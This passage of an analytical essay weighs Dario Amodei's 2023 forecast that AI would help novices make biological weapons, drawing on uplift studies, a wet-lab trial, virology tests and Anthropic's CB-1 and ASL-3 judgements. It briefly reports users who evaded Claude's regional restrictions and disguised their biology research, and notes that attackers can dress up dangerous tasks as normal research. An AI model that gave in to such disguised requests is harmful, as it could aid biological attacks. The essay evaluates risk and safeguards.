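Amodei thought the best objection was one he had rarely seen, that bad actors might not want to use AI for biological attacks even if it could help them. A biological weapon may infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular people, and an attack takes months of careful work, which demands more patience than most disturbed individuals have. Sceptics had raised a version of this objection, including Jefferson and colleagues in the study that Thorstad cited. Amodei considered a lack of motive "very flimsy protection". He argued that motives change, that ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers can be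 very patient, and that the wrong motive only has to appear once. He said he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they became possible, but he saw a serious risk of a major attack over a few years, with deaths possibly in the millions.

Amodei's standard for new laws had moved closer to that of his critics. He complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme actions "without having the evidence that would justify them", and he wanted to start with limited rules while people found out whether the evidence supported stronger ones. Later in 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had concluded in those earlier years that transparency was the right approach, because laws written too soon might miss the real dangers. In July 2023, however, he had asked the Senate to require models to pass tests before release.

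In the second essay, Amodei again asked for such tests. They would cover four dangers, including biological weapons, and the government could block a release. He wrote that "the risks are clearly here", but his main example was the ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to threaten computer security. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow".

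## What tests and events have shown since 2023

### Planning on paper

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study comparing people who had an LLM with people who had only the internet. Nobody had made this comparison at the time of the hearing. Both studies tested models from 2023, so their results are relevant to Amodei's second step, his claim that the AI of the time could fill in some of the missing knowledge, but unreliably.

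Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) at RAND had twelve teams of three play attackers for *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had one of two unnamed LLMs. Eight experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9. No team wrote a workable plan. The teams with an LLM averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64).

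The comparison group had only four teams, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than whether it had an LLM. An extra team that was very experienced with LLMs got the highest score, but Mouton and colleagues attributed this to careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the model. One of the two LLMs also refused many questions, so the study partly measured how well that model's safeguards worked, while Amodei was forecasting what would happen without adequate safeguards.

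OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of GPT-4, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists in that half had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Gryphon Scientific, the firm that had tested Anthropic's model, wrote the study's five tasks and graded the answers. Average accuracy scores, out of 10, were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

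Walsh (2024) warned that both groups may have overstated their conclusions. RAND had announced that LLMs do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, but its study covered only the writing of plans. The two results make a huge effect in 2023 unlikely, but they fit Amodei's description of that year's models about as well as they fit the sceptics'. They also do not test his forecast, since Mouton and colleagues did not measure how far the models were from being useful.

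### Knowledge and troubleshooting

Models then improved very quickly on written tests. The best known is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about problems in virology laboratories, including practical points that are hard to look up. In the hardest version, an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. By 2025 the leading model outperformed 94% of them. According to Anthropic, Claude went from below the experts' average to well above it within a year.

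This supports the part of Amodei's third step that concerns speed. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because VCT questions come from experts who already know what the problem is and how to describe it, and a novice in a laboratory may not know either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's score on the text-only questions, says that the VCT measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

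Anthropic ran a trial closer to the threat, comparing people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon with and without Claude. It published figures in May 2025 in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4. Each group had 8 to 10 people. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. The ratio was 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and had been 1.53 for the earlier Sonnet 3.7.

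Outsiders lacked figures like these in 2023. The groups were so small that the figures give only a rough idea of the trend, but they show a clear gain over the internet and a larger one for the most capable model. However, everyone in the trial, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error. In May 2025 the model supplied many of the missing pieces, but not all.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a still larger gain. They tested 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology on problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with the internet alone, and others could also use several LLMs, mostly from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone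 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The novices' fourfold gain from using LLMs over the internet is good evidence for Amodei's first step, because it suggests that a search engine is a poor substitute for an LLM on these problems. It also counters the sceptics' claim in 2023 that everything was on Google. But the LLMs often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them, even on work done at a desk.

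### Work in the laboratory

The sceptics' main point was that a lack of knowledge is not what stops most attackers. Testing this requires a wet-lab study, in which people do physical laboratory work. Anthropic ran a small one in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic procedures. It found no uplift from AI, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. With so few participants, the result was at most a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had supposed.

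Anthropic then helped fund a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The other funder was Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, these novices worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

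Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.76).

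The other results were slightly better for the LLMs. In growing cells, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The LLM group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that an LLM made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So LLMs probably helped modestly, though they may not have helped at all, and an effect as large as the fourfold gain on written problems is very unlikely.

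Part of the explanation is that the models often got the harder technical choices wrong, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM. Over the eight weeks, the people with LLMs came to think less of the LLMs' help, while those without became more convinced that an LLM would have helped them.

The study by Hong and colleagues is the best public evidence for the sceptics. The same generation of models that beat virologists on a written test made little difference to novices' hands-on work. This result also counts against the case Brent and McKelvey made for RAND in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argued that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that three models from 2024 could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Their evidence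 was conversations in which the models gave accurate instructions. Hong and colleagues tested whether novices succeed with such help, and most still failed, even with newer models.

Brent and McKelvey may still be partly right about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without AI. The practical barrier in that task was therefore lower than expected.

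The trial was also too small for such a difficult set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the much lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Righetti, who co-authored the trial, had assumed a gain of ten percentage points from AI in his own risk estimate. On a roughly similar measure, the LLM group's rate was 1.4 points lower than the internet group's. But the 95% interval extends to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, or about 17%, which would be a rise of nearly 11 points. His assumption now looks high, but the trial does not quite rule it out.

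The trial removed obstacles that real attackers would face by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work and not requiring anyone to combine the stages into one project. But a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks, and practised users could get more from the models. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result also applies only to models from the very start of Amodei's window, which ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

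### What Anthropic decided about its own models

Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having found that the model could help people make biological weapons. *Activating ASL-3 protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required the stricter safeguards unless it could show that a model was far enough below the danger threshold. In the planning trial, Anthropic had set an uplift of 2.8 or less as acceptable and 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, which was acceptable but too close to the limit for the company to rule the danger out.

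The safeguards included automatic filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Ho and Berg (2025) examined Anthropic's choice of safeguards, along with the biological testing of eight AI companies, for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that LLMs could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and nobody could rule it out. That verdict is reasonable, and it is compatible with both Thorstad's view of the evidence and Anthropic's choice.

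Ho and Berg also found that outsiders still had to take much of the testing on trust. For example, outsiders could not tell how Anthropic chose its uplift threshold of 5. The internet group scored 25%, so an uplift of 5 would require a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could reach the threshold. Anthropic could have explained its choice without helping an attacker. It still published more than its competitors, and Ho and Berg found no published biological testing from four of the eight companies.

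In 2026 Anthropic began reporting on two new thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as teams with expert backing and moderate resources, to do the same with novel weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. CB-1 is very close to what Amodei forecast in 2023.

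Anthropic's language about CB-1 became firmer with each of three models:

- In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Claude Mythos Preview passed CB-1. The model could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts substantial time, so the company applied strong safeguards.
- For Mythos 5, Anthropic said that it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities.
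- For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had them.

The second of these came within Amodei's window. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, already refers to Fable 5, which Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5. The card calls Fable 5 the company's most capable generally available model, so Mythos 5.1 and its counterpart Fable 5.1 must have come later, at or after the end of the window.

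Anthropic judged that none of the three models reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. In tests of Mythos Preview, experts praised its ability to combine published knowledge but found it weak at work that needed new approaches. No participant who used it to construct a catastrophic scenario produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones. The model seemed to amplify people's existing abilities, so it would help Amodei's novices less than trained scientists.

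These findings are better evidence than Anthropic's statements in 2023 because the company defined its thresholds and described its tests, but they are still the company's own judgements. Anthropic admitted that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on subjective assessments. A reader who accepted Thorstad's objection in 2023 could fairly ask for an outside check on CB-1 as well.

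### Blocked users and the lack of an attack

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked accounts whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. According to a CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026), the company found about 35 separate research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity and described five cases in detail. The users had bypassed regional restrictions on Claude and tried to hide the purpose of their research.

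Anthropic could not be certain whether any of the working scientists in the five cases intended harm, and it did not name their institutions or countries. Research on dangerous diseases and toxins often has a legitimate purpose, and a scientist in a region where Claude is not available would have to evade the controls even to do ordinary work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the opposite difficulty, that skilled people who want to cause harm can make dangerous tasks look like normal research.

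The report shows that people with relevant skills found Claude useful for sensitive biology. It is only weak evidence about Amodei's fourth step, which was about people who previously lacked the technical capability, because working scientists are the least likely to need an LLM to acquire it.

No one is known to have carried out a large-scale biological attack with AI's help. This is weak evidence about whether AI has the capabilities that were forecast, because biological attacks are rare in any case, and especially because safeguards are now in place. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years (about one in 5,800), and the biological attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each.

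A few years without a major epidemic are weak evidence about whether AI has raised the risk. At the lower annual rate given by the median expert in the forecasting survey, 0.3%, the chance of three years without one is about 99%. At the higher rate, 1.5%, it is about 96%. Three such years are therefore almost equally likely whether or not AI has raised the risk fivefold.

### Grading the forecast

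The written tests and the laboratory trial support different parts of Amodei's argument. The fourth step needs two grades because the only large trial of physical work used models from the start of the period his forecast covered, and models improved a great deal before that period ended.

| Step of the claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some of the necessary knowledge is hard to find on Google or in textbooks | Supported | Novices did far better on difficult problems with LLMs than with the internet alone |
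| 2. The AI of 2023 could supply some of it, but unreliably | Supported | Gryphon's tests found accurate answers mixed with errors, and the early comparisons found little or no uplift |
| 3. There was a substantial risk that AI would supply all of it by 2025 or 2026 | Unclear | Knowledge grew very quickly, but plans written with AI still had critical failures |
| 4. Many more people could gain the technical capability: models of mid-2025 | Not supported | Novices with LLMs did no better at completing the core laboratory tasks |
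| 4. The same step: models of mid-2026 | Unclear | Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, on evidence that outsiders cannot fully check |

The third step is hard to judge because Amodei spoke of a "substantial risk". If he meant even odds, as he suggested on the podcast, his forecast could have been reasonable even if AI never supplied the last few pieces. The speed of progress on the VCT makes his worry look better founded than it did in 2023. The critical failures show that doing well on most of the questions doesn't mean a model can guide someone through the whole process.

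Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models could do the most to settle the last row, but the new trial would need about four times as many participants as the 2025 one. If about 6.6% of novices succeed with only the internet, a study needs roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.
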